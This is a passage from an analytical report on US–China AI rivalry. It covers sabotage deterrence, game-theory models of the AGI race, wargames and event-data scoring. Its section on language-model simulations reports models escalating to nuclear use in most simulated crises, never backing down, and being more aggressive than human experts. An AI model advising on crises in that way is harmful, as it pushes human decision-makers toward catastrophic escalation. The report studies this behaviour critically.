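| China is half as likely to fear losing power | 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 13% |
| The US is half as likely to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 13% |
| The US is half as likely to back down, and China attacks less readily because it expects this | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 8% |

The 0.4 in the last row is only an illustration.

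Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication does not require independence, because each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. The result can be wrong if someone instead estimates each factor separately, as an average over all possible scenarios, and then multiplies the averages.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, leaders in both capitals become convinced that superintelligence is near and dangerous, and the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. In the other, they remain sceptical, and the factors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The factors still average 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 across the two futures, but the chance that all three premises hold is 65% in the first and 6% in the second, which averages to 35%.

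Now suppose that the first future is a war scare over Taiwan, which makes Beijing more willing to attack but Washington less willing to yield. With factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 in the crisis and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 in calmer times, the averages are unchanged and the overall chance is 22%. In both examples, the averages don't show how much the chance depends on which future occurs.

Another problem is that the 25%, read literally, is the chance that China's attacks delay American developers by six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney's second premise already requires the six-month delay, which will have happened whether or not the United States backs down. On that reading, the chance of the delay alone is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

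Even the 42% estimate leaves out some routes. Washington might slow down because of a threat, before any attack. Beijing might also sabotage American projects just to keep up, without fearing the loss of its power. The estimate also has no end date, so it cannot be compared directly with a forecast for, say, 2030.

The reader who commented on training costs put the three factors at about 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. This differs sharply from Delaney's estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the reader's 95% covered milder actions such as cyberattacks and didn't require them to cause a six-month delay. The same reader put China's willingness to carry out direct strikes at about 20%.

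### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Those who reject MAIM still have to say what a government should do if a rival seems close to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney sketch one option, which they call risky. The United States could harden its AI projects, make them more difficult to observe and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. This would leave the United States a chance of winning the race, but it would also leave Beijing with the fear that MAIM is supposed to remove.

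Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It starts from the view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries will still need testing, and factories will still have to make the products. If so, no single moment will give one country absolute power or justify a preventive war.

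The plan has four parts. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and support it with openness and with cooperation against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress and on AI accidents. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing to recover from disasters.

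A promise not to attack is easy to break, as Mazarr recognises, so the plan relies more on resilience than on trust. Resilience also helps against terrorists and runaway systems, which MAIM's threats against states do not. The plan's weakness is that it assumes gradual progress. If AI research accelerates as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a country that had protected its power stations would still fall further behind each week.

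Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposed a related plan on 27 April 2026 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They modelled it on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They would make the American AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as these appear. They present Rideout as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to keep options open afterwards, rather than to win or slow the race.

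This makes Rideout less dependent than Mazarr's plan on a forecast of how AI will develop, but it still assumes that a country can adapt quickly enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that the decisive advantage could come too fast for that. An anonymous online review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises the same objection and two others. It describes proposals for a new response agency and an intelligence centre for AI, and doubts that new bureaucracies would speed anything up. It also sees a contradiction in telling supporters of MAIM that nobody can reliably detect the approach of AGI while relying on an intelligence centre to spot dangerous AI applications early. The contradiction is only partial, because a new weapon usually leaves more traces, such as tests and deployments, than a change in a laboratory's research methods.

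| Strategy | Main threat or promise | Treatment of one's own data centres | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Sabotage of any bid for dominance | Leave them visible and vulnerable | Rivals can recognise the bid in time |
| Hardening and retaliation | Massive retaliation for any attack | Protect and conceal them | The rival believes the threat and accepts falling behind |
| Resilient Equilibrium | A promise not to attack AI projects | Protect and disperse them | Superintelligence arrives gradually |
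| Rideout | Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons | Make them more resilient | A country can adapt as fast as the danger grows |

Protection also has practical limits. Mueller notes that a government must spend money and accept slower research before any attack occurs, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. For attacks that require few resources, such as some cyberattacks, even a small chance of success may make an attempt worthwhile.

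MAIM and its alternatives conflict most sharply over hardening. On the eight-rung ladder, moving a data centre underground is only open competition (rung 3). Mazarr would welcome the move because it makes a first strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja would think a state that refused inspections and buried its projects was confirming its belligerent intentions. Chinese or American planners who accepted MAIM's logic might therefore see the construction of an underground data centre as a reason to attack before it was finished.

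## Estimating whether a side will escalate: game models and wargames

Whether a government would attack a half-built data centre depends on what its leaders expect to gain and how they think the other side would respond. Analysts study such decisions mainly with game models and wargames. In a game model, they give each outcome a value and work out which choice serves each side best. In a wargame, they put people into an invented crisis and watch what they decide.

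A game model makes it easy to see which assumption produced a result, but the modeller has to choose how much each side values each outcome. Wargame players bring their own values, which may differ from those of the people who would decide in a real crisis.

### One round or many

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

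| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

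The result can change if the governments face the choice every year. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. A government that races first gains 2 points that year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3). If it gives each year δ times the weight of the year before, the later losses total 2δ/(1 − δ). They match or exceed the 2-point gain when δ is at least 0.5, so restraint can hold. Mutual racing remains stable too, so a high δ makes restraint possible but not certain.

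A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next round. If it values next year at 90% of this year, but sees a 50% chance that somebody reaches AGI first and ends the race, its δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and restraint fails. If it puts that chance at 20%, its δ is 0.72 and restraint can hold. If both governments know exactly which round is the last, they race from the start. Nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both will race then. Since they will race then whatever happens earlier, the threat of retaliation can't deter racing in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

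Secret racing also makes restraint harder. If the other side needs two years to notice, the cheating side collects 5 points twice before the punishment starts, so restraint requires δ² to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of at least about 0.71. A government with a δ of 0.6 would therefore keep an agreement if inspectors could catch cheating within a year but break it if they needed two, which shows why verification is so valuable. But a single false alarm from inspectors would start a permanent race in this model.

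### RAND's model of the race

Analysts can also ask where the payoffs come from. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two identical countries reaches AGI first. The winner gets A, and the other country gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. Each can develop AI carefully or hurry. If only one hurries, the careful one still wins with a probability x of less than one half. If either hurries, both lose an amount c, which stands for the danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

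If its rival is careful, a country that hurries raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but hurrying also brings a loss of c. If the gain exceeds c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries hurry. If c is larger, the race is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both hurry.

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain from hurrying is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the loss from the danger is 10, each country hurries whatever the other does. If the loss is 30, a country prefers to be careful when its rival is careful, but prefers to hurry when its rival hurries, because it faces the danger either way and hurrying improves its odds. It should therefore be careful only if it puts the chance of a careful rival at 16/30 (about 53%) or more. With a loss of 20, that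 threshold rises to 80%. So even if Washington and Beijing agree that haste is dangerous, each also has to expect the other to act on that belief. Abraham and colleagues accordingly stress ways to share information and check commitments.

The argument for matching a reckless rival depends on the assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. That is doubtful, because two projects create more chances for an accident. If the second hurried project in the example raised the danger by more than 16 points, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival hurried.

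In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary progress until it does. Restraint gets harder to sustain in this version as AGI seems closer. Suppose the danger cost is 10, so that hurrying brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives, and each country sticks to one policy. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, mutual care is stable when a careful country earns at least 0.7 points more per round than it would by hurrying while the other took care. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 points more.

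When AGI is far off, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to keep both countries careful if they earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both hurry. It is unclear whether they do today, since AI companies make much of their money by releasing stronger models sooner.

Hurrying is only open competition, rung 3 of the eight-rung ladder. So the RAND model helps explain why neither country slows down, but an analyst can't use it to judge whether one of them will attack the other's project.

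### When the players can sabotage each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes the option for the two countries to sabotage each other. In a single round, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with sabotage in place of racing, so the stable outcome is on rung 6.

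Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, both of which make the situation less stable. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although in the textbook version repetition makes restraint possible. One plausible explanation is that the damage from sabotage lasts. In the textbook game each round starts afresh, but a country whose project has just failed may be too weak to punish the attacker next time, which rewards whoever acts early. The only addition that helps is letting the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up for both countries, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

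The public record of the US–China rivalry doesn't show constant mutual sabotage. Successful sabotage might be secret, but it is at least as likely that leaders fear retaliation more than the single-round game allows for.

Researchers disagree about how much shared danger encourages restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which countries race towards AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose arriving first is worth −5, arriving second is worth −10, and the outcome if nobody builds AGI is worth zero. A country that is sure somebody will build AGI prefers to arrive first, even though everyone would be better off if nobody built it. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

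Other papers are more hopeful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends the RAND model to calculate how high the costs must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's interest. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state.

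Whether a country benefits from holding back depends largely on what happens if it does so alone. Holding back does little for it if its rival would go ahead regardless and a disaster would strike both countries, but is worthwhile if it would lead the rival to hold back too or make a disaster much less likely. Which case applies depends on AI and on the other government, so more algebra can't settle it.

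### When an attack looks worthwhile

A preventive attack is one that a state makes because it expects to be worse off later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. Burdette and Demelash studied whether AGI could provoke preventive attacks, first in a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and then in the RAND report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They looked at three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, though an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI seemed more likely than an attack to prevent one.

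The study names four variables, according to extracts in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark (2025), *Import AI 430*): the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

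A simple inequality shows how these variables interact. An attack looks better than doing nothing when

probability of domination × loss from domination × chance that the attack succeeds > expected cost of war.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A side loses 100 points if its rival dominates it and 200 if there is a war. An attack has a 20% chance of starting a war, so the expected loss from attacking is 40 points.

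| What the leaders believe | Probability of domination | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will matter, but probably not decide everything | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | 40 | No |
| The rival will almost certainly dominate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36 | 40 | No |
| The rival will almost certainly dominate, and an attack would probably work | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63 | 40 | Yes |
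| AGI will probably not decide everything, but war may well come anyway | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | 10 | Yes |

The last row shows that fatalism about war is dangerous because it can make an attack look worthwhile. These leaders have the same modest view of AGI as those in the first row, but they expect a 15% chance of war even if they do nothing. An attack raises that chance to 20%, so they count only the extra 5 percentage points against attacking, which comes to 0.05 × 200 = 10.

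The inequality compares an attack only with doing nothing. In the third row, the leaders' expected loss is 90 if they do nothing and 67 if they attack, with 27 from domination and 40 from the risk of war. Now suppose they could steal the rival's model instead, which would add 5 points to their loss but cut the chance of domination to 0.4. Their expected loss would be 45, so theft would be a better choice than attack. An analyst who leaves out the milder options will overestimate the risk that a side will escalate to the highest rungs.

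Such calculations are better for showing the direction of a change than for deciding whether a side will escalate. If each of the three numbers on the left is 50% too high, their product is more than three times its correct value.

The inequality also helps classify ways of preventing an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller divides them into protection, punishment and reassurance. Protection, such as hardening or hiding a site, lowers the chance of success. The threat of punishment raises the expected cost, though not for an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. Reassurance, such as openness or shared technology, makes domination seem less likely or less bad.

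The RAND study favours protecting data centres by dispersing, hardening and duplicating them. If this cut the attack's chance of success in the third row from 0.7 to 0.4, the benefit would fall to 36 and the attack would no longer look worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller rely on the same effect in their Rideout strategy.

### How the incentives shift as AGI approaches

The temptation to attack will change during the race. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the race into four phases. The phases in the table are CNAS's, and the other columns are this report's application of the inequality to each phase.

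| Phase | What changes | Most tempting moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Domination is uncertain and it isn't clear which project matters most | Faster research, export controls, theft |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | The other expects domination soon and may see a single project to stop | Sabotage by the state that is behind |
| One state has AGI | The owner may have better means of attack, while the other state has more to fear and less chance of success | Attack by the owner to keep its monopoly, theft by the other |
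| Both states have AGI | Neither has a monopoly to protect or prevent | Competition over how to use it |

CNAS's advice to Washington covers two of these situations. It recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they would block a Chinese AGI project. If China develops AGI first, CNAS wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology, which would be a rung 5 move.

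CNAS also doubts that AGI alone would make a country dominant. Leaders who share this doubt will put a lower probability on domination, even in the third phase.

The phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government could then spend years wondering whether its rival was close to AGI. Sarah Kreps thinks this long uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because each side would know where it stood. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, since rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness at least as much as on speed, but governments that are racing hard have good reasons to hide their progress.

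### Wargames with human players

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and leading technology companies as AI develops over several years. The game's developers based their conclusions on what facilitators saw in 43 games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), companies generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI.

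The facilitators also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Critics of export controls make the same argument. But the game puts its players in something like a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is weak evidence that real governments would race. It is more useful for showing what players do once a race is under way.

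RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, which it calls "Day After" games. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers, who meet to recommend a response to a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

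The players disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter Chinese progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a claimed breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage, because they had to judge the company's claim and the Chinese timetable for themselves.

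Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, Robot Insurgency, opened with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The most important analytical need was to establish who or what was responsible, because the right response to other countries depended on it. The US–China incident channel is supposed to address this problem.

In these exercises, the scenario fixes what China does, and no Chinese team responds to the American move. The exercises can therefore show why American officials might choose a risky option, but not whether Beijing would back down or retaliate.

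Other games have included AI in a crisis over Taiwan. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), which ran from August 2023 to November 2024, people from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension grew between China and the United States. In July 2026, CSIS had members of the US House of Representatives respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, some of which used AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Elected politicians are better stand-ins for real decision-makers than students or consultants, though a legislator wouldn't normally order a response.

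None of these games can give a reliable probability of escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, complain that most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled differences between them. Players' backgrounds affect their choices, and a game encourages them to act when real officials might wait.

The small number of groups that play a wargame is by itself a serious limit. Suppose six groups play the same crisis and none of them attacks. Even if the true chance of an attack were 39%, that would happen about one time in twenty. The organisers could conclude that an attack wasn't the usual outcome, but not that it was unlikely.

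### Simulations with language models

Language models can cheaply play the same crisis hundreds of times, which makes small samples less of a problem. But the results are evidence about the models, and only indirectly about governments.

The study that started this line of work, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 run eight imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

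Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers indicating their severity. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

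League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines greatly changed how the models played. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of eight with a deadline. It had seemed passive until it faced defeat by a fixed date, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. This is a small number of games, but the finding matters for the AI rivalry because a belief that AGI will soon settle the contest works much like a deadline.

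League and Dawson expected similar results from their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, but didn't get them. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had explicit instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

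This suggests that the goal a designer writes into the game matters more than any general tendency of the models to escalate. League and Dawson attribute the rival explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that models learn from texts with a lot about deterrence theory and coercion and much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they can't say which difference was responsible.

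*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested eight newer models on scenarios written by experts, and they looked far more cautious. They almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, but they threatened to use them much more often. Their answers frequently changed from one run to the next, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. The country a model represented affected its choices more than sentences urging a nuclear strike did. If the same model plays both the United States and China in a simulation, differences between the two sides may therefore reflect how people have written about each country.

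Part of the gap between 95% and "almost never" comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, and a game counted toward the 95% if either side made a single nuclear strike. If each player had a 10% chance of making a nuclear strike on each turn, about 97% of games would include at least one. Even a 1% chance would lead to at least one strike in 28% of games. A model may therefore look much safer when it answers one question than it would over a long crisis.

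The models' choices can also be compared with people's. Payne cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to the way the scenario was framed. Payne's simulated nuclear wars are therefore much better evidence about the advice an official might get from a language model in a crisis than about what Trump or Xi would do.

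### Where the methods disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over who would attack. In Intelligence Rising, the governments that attacked were falling behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash thought an attack was more likely from a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly. Both may be right about different phases, since the game's players usually acted before the leader had deployed its system. But players who order a strike don't risk a real nuclear war, so the game probably exaggerates how willing a weaker state would be to attack a stronger one.

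The repeated game and Payne's simulations also differ on the effect of threats. In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation makes restraint possible, and MAIM relies on a similar idea. In Payne's simulations, crises escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible. The game model assumes that a player who gives in returns to a tolerable outcome, whereas Payne's games always ended with a winner and a loser, which left the players little reason to give in. This difference supports tying MAIM's threats to particular methods of development, so that a government that complied could keep most of its project.

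The methods agree more closely on how beliefs affect escalation. A large first-mover advantage turns the RAND race into a prisoner's dilemma, raises the odds of attack in the study by Burdette and Demelash, and made the players in Two Moonshots more aggressive. All three pieces of work come from RAND and share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, analysts can watch budgets, speeches and emergency powers for signs that a government has come to believe that the first country to reach AGI will win for good.

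The United States and China may differ in how much importance they give AGI, although the RAND race model treats them as identical. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. If so, Chinese leaders currently have less reason to fear an American breakthrough than a symmetrical model implies, and American leaders may be wrong to assume that Beijing sees the race as they do.

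## Scoring events on a scale from cooperation to conflict

Forecasting what Beijing or Washington will do next requires a starting point, and since the 1960s political scientists have tried to supply one by turning news reports into numerical scores. A monthly score for US–China relations can reveal a slow change that someone reading one story at a time would miss, but it can also hide the one act that mattered that month.

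### From a news story to a monthly score

Suppose a news agency reports that the US commerce secretary criticised China's new licence rules for rare earths. A coder, or a program with lists of names and verbs, records the date, the United States as the source of the act, China as its target and a code for criticism. The coder then looks up a score for how friendly or hostile that kind of act is. Finally, the coder combines all the month's scores, usually by adding or averaging them.

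The codes come from a few standard lists. One is Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS), whose original data cover international events reported in a single newspaper, *The New York Times*, from 1966 to 1978 (McClelland 1984, *World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) Project, 1966-1978*). Most current data use a later list, CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which divides 20 broad classes into finer codes.

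Yonamine (2012), in *Working with Event Data*, counts more than 500 defensible ways to combine actors, actions and periods, and complains that researchers seldom explain their choice. The choice of actors is especially important for AI. For example, if Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distillation, a program that identifies actors only by nationality will record the United States accusing China. CAMEO can add letters to a country's code to mark an actor as a business or part of a government, so analysts can exclude companies if they want to count only acts of state.

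### Goldstein's panel

With codes alone, a researcher can count events but can't judge whether three protests outweigh one visit. To make such comparisons possible, Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, asked a small panel of international relations faculty to rate the types of event. The resulting scale runs from −10 for a military attack to +8.3 for military aid. Goldstein then used the new scores to repeat several earlier studies of how great powers reciprocate each other's behaviour, and the relationships became slightly more statistically significant.

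That is modest support for a scale that so much research depends on. Yonamine calls the survey method questionable and notes that the panel of scholars came from the University of Southern California. Their judgments can't show how officials in Beijing would rank the same acts.

The 1992 scores in the table come from *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*. The 2007 scores are those Schrodt's *CAMEO Scale* lists for the nearest CAMEO codes.

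| Event | 1992 score | 2007 score |
|---|---|---|
| Give military aid | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| Make a substantive or formal agreement | +6.5 | +8.0 |
| Suspend or ease sanctions | +2.9 | +7.0 |
| Agree to meet or negotiate | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Host a visit | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Meet or consult | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| State a policy | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Criticise | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Threaten sanctions | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Break off negotiations | −3.8 | −6.5 |
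| Display or mobilise armed forces | −7.6 | −7.2 |
| Impose an embargo or sanctions | No code (nearest: punish or deprive, −5.6) | −8.0 |
| Attack with military force | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The −8 for an embargo therefore comes from the 2007 table, not from Goldstein's 1992 table. Goldstein scored a display of armed force as worse than economic punishment, but the 2007 table scores an embargo as worse than a display of force. For an older scale, Azar and Sloan asked 18 scholars in the 1970s how many times more hostile each class of event was than a neutral one. Their answers, reproduced in *Event Data Coding Systems* (2000), give 29 for the class that includes sanctions and 102 for a major war with occupation and many deaths. Sanctions therefore score less than a third as high as a major war, whereas an embargo in the 2007 table scores four-fifths as high as a military attack.

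The scale also doesn't distinguish between degrees of severe violence. Schrodt gives −10 both to a fight with small arms and to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, so most rungs of Kahn's ladder would get the same score. At the friendly end, small differences in wording can change the score a lot. "Consult" scores +1, a meeting in a third country +2.5 and "engage in negotiation" +7, and a coder could plausibly choose any of them for the 2024 AI talks in Geneva.

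### What the eight rungs would score

The 2007 table has no code for an export control or a cyber operation, so a coder has to choose the closest match. The matches below are approximate.

| Rung | Closest codes in the 2007 table | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint safety research | Share intelligence or information | +7.0 |
| 2. Official talks and incident channels | Consult; sign a formal agreement | +1.0 to +8.0 |
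| 3. Open competition | None, since a domestic subsidy has no foreign target | No score |
| 4. Export controls and countermeasures | Administrative sanctions; embargo | −5.0 to −8.0 |
| 5. Espionage and model theft | Accuse of espionage; confiscate property | −2.0 or −9.2 |
| 6. Covert sabotage | Destroy property, if anyone finds out | −9.2 |
| 7. Overt cyberattack | Destroy property | −9.2 |
| 8. Physical attack and war | Blockade; conventional military force | −9.5 to −10.0 |

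Event data capture secret operations poorly because they depend on published reports. Spying that nobody discovers produces no story and no score. When a victim discovers it, the story is usually about the accusation, which scores −2 and counts as an act by the accuser. The disclosure of Volt Typhoon in May 2023 would therefore enter the data as mild American hostility towards China, years after some of the intrusions began. If such entries became more common, the reason could be more hacking, better detection or a government more willing to complain. A scheme called IDEA has a code for covert monitoring, but it can't be applied to operations that stay secret.

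Technical rules are public but hard to classify. A coder might treat the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed firms as a policy statement (0), administrative sanctions (−5) or an embargo (−8). A program might find no US–China event, because the rule didn't single out China. None of these results reflects how many companies the rule affected. An export control applies every day but makes news mainly when a government issues or changes it.

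Some newer schemes, such as that of the online event service GDELT Cloud, give technology its own category. However, GDELT Cloud's documentation lists sanctions as speech acts, alongside threats and demands.

### Machine-coded news

The largest set of US–China data is the *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*, by Xun Pang of Peking University. It draws on GDELT, a project that uses software to monitor and code the world's news, and contains 1,772,126 events from January 1979 to April 2026, an average of about 100 a day.

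Event data are not a fair sample of what happens, however many events they record. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Statistical Characteristics of Event Data*, point out that the media report a tiny fraction of each day's events and do not choose them at random. Reporters are more likely to cover a war than a street crime, and more likely to cover the outbreak of a war than its continuation. A rise in recorded hostility can therefore mean that newspapers have become more interested in the subject.

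Software also misclassifies stories. The site's *Risk Analysis* page lists the 20 US–China events with the most mentions in the news. Nine are "consultations" in January 2020, and six of those involve Wuhan. The first on the list is a consultation between Wuhan and Chicago on 30 January, scored +2.8. That day, US health officials announced that the new coronavirus had spread from one person to another in Chicago, after a traveller brought it from Wuhan. The program apparently classified the story as a visit.

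The same supposed visit appears again in the list, with Chicago as the visitor and a score of +1.9. Entering both sides of a meeting is reasonable if the analyst keeps American and Chinese acts separate, but pooling them counts each meeting twice and an embargo only once.

### Events chosen by a language model

A language model can instead select a few important events. *Global Geopolitical Events Database* (Xiang) describes a database of 833,485 such events, covering all pairs of the 193 UN members from 1950 to 2024. For *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search for each pair's major political events in each year, code them under CAMEO and score them from −10 to +10. The model could adjust the standard scores to the context.

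The team divides each year's average by ten and blends it into a running score between −1 and +1, in which the weight of past events shrinks by 30% a year. If a pair of countries has the same number of events every year, the newest year supplies 30% of the score. If the number triples in the newest year, that year supplies about 56%. The US–China score fell by roughly 0.26 around the 2018 trade war, while the similarity of their UN votes, a common alternative measure, changed little.

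Human coders' scores agree reasonably well with the language model's. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan 2025), trained coders reconstructed the events for 200 combinations of country pair and year without seeing the model's answers. Their annual scores correlated with the model's at 0.80, compared with 0.76 between coders, and only three of the model's 856 events were fabricated. The US–China pair may be harder to score than most. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment from Historical Events* (Fan 2026), different language models agreed less on five major pairs, including this one (a correlation of 0.82), than on a random sample (0.88).

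The database's main weakness for AI is that it omits relevant events. For 2024 it lists seven US–China events, with scores that average −2.43 and range from +4.5 for a meeting of defence chiefs to −8 for Chinese military exercises around Taiwan. It includes the addition of 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List for supporting Russia's defence industry (−7), but omits the Geneva talks on AI, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the December controls on chipmaking tools and the Chinese ban on mineral exports that followed.

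If an analyst added these four events, scoring the talks at +2.5, the statement at +3.4 as an expression of accord, and each restriction at −8 as an embargo, the average would be −2.46. A reader could not tell from the average that most of the year's AI diplomacy was missing.

The data are also annual, so they can't show a crisis that starts and ends within a few weeks. And the model selected these events after it had become clearer which ones mattered.

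### The USIP barometer

*Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (Goertz, Diehl and colleagues, 2023) presents a measure, funded by the US Institute of Peace (USIP), that counts only military confrontations. It gives 2,631 pairs of states a monthly score between 0 and 1,000 for the years 1900 to 2015.

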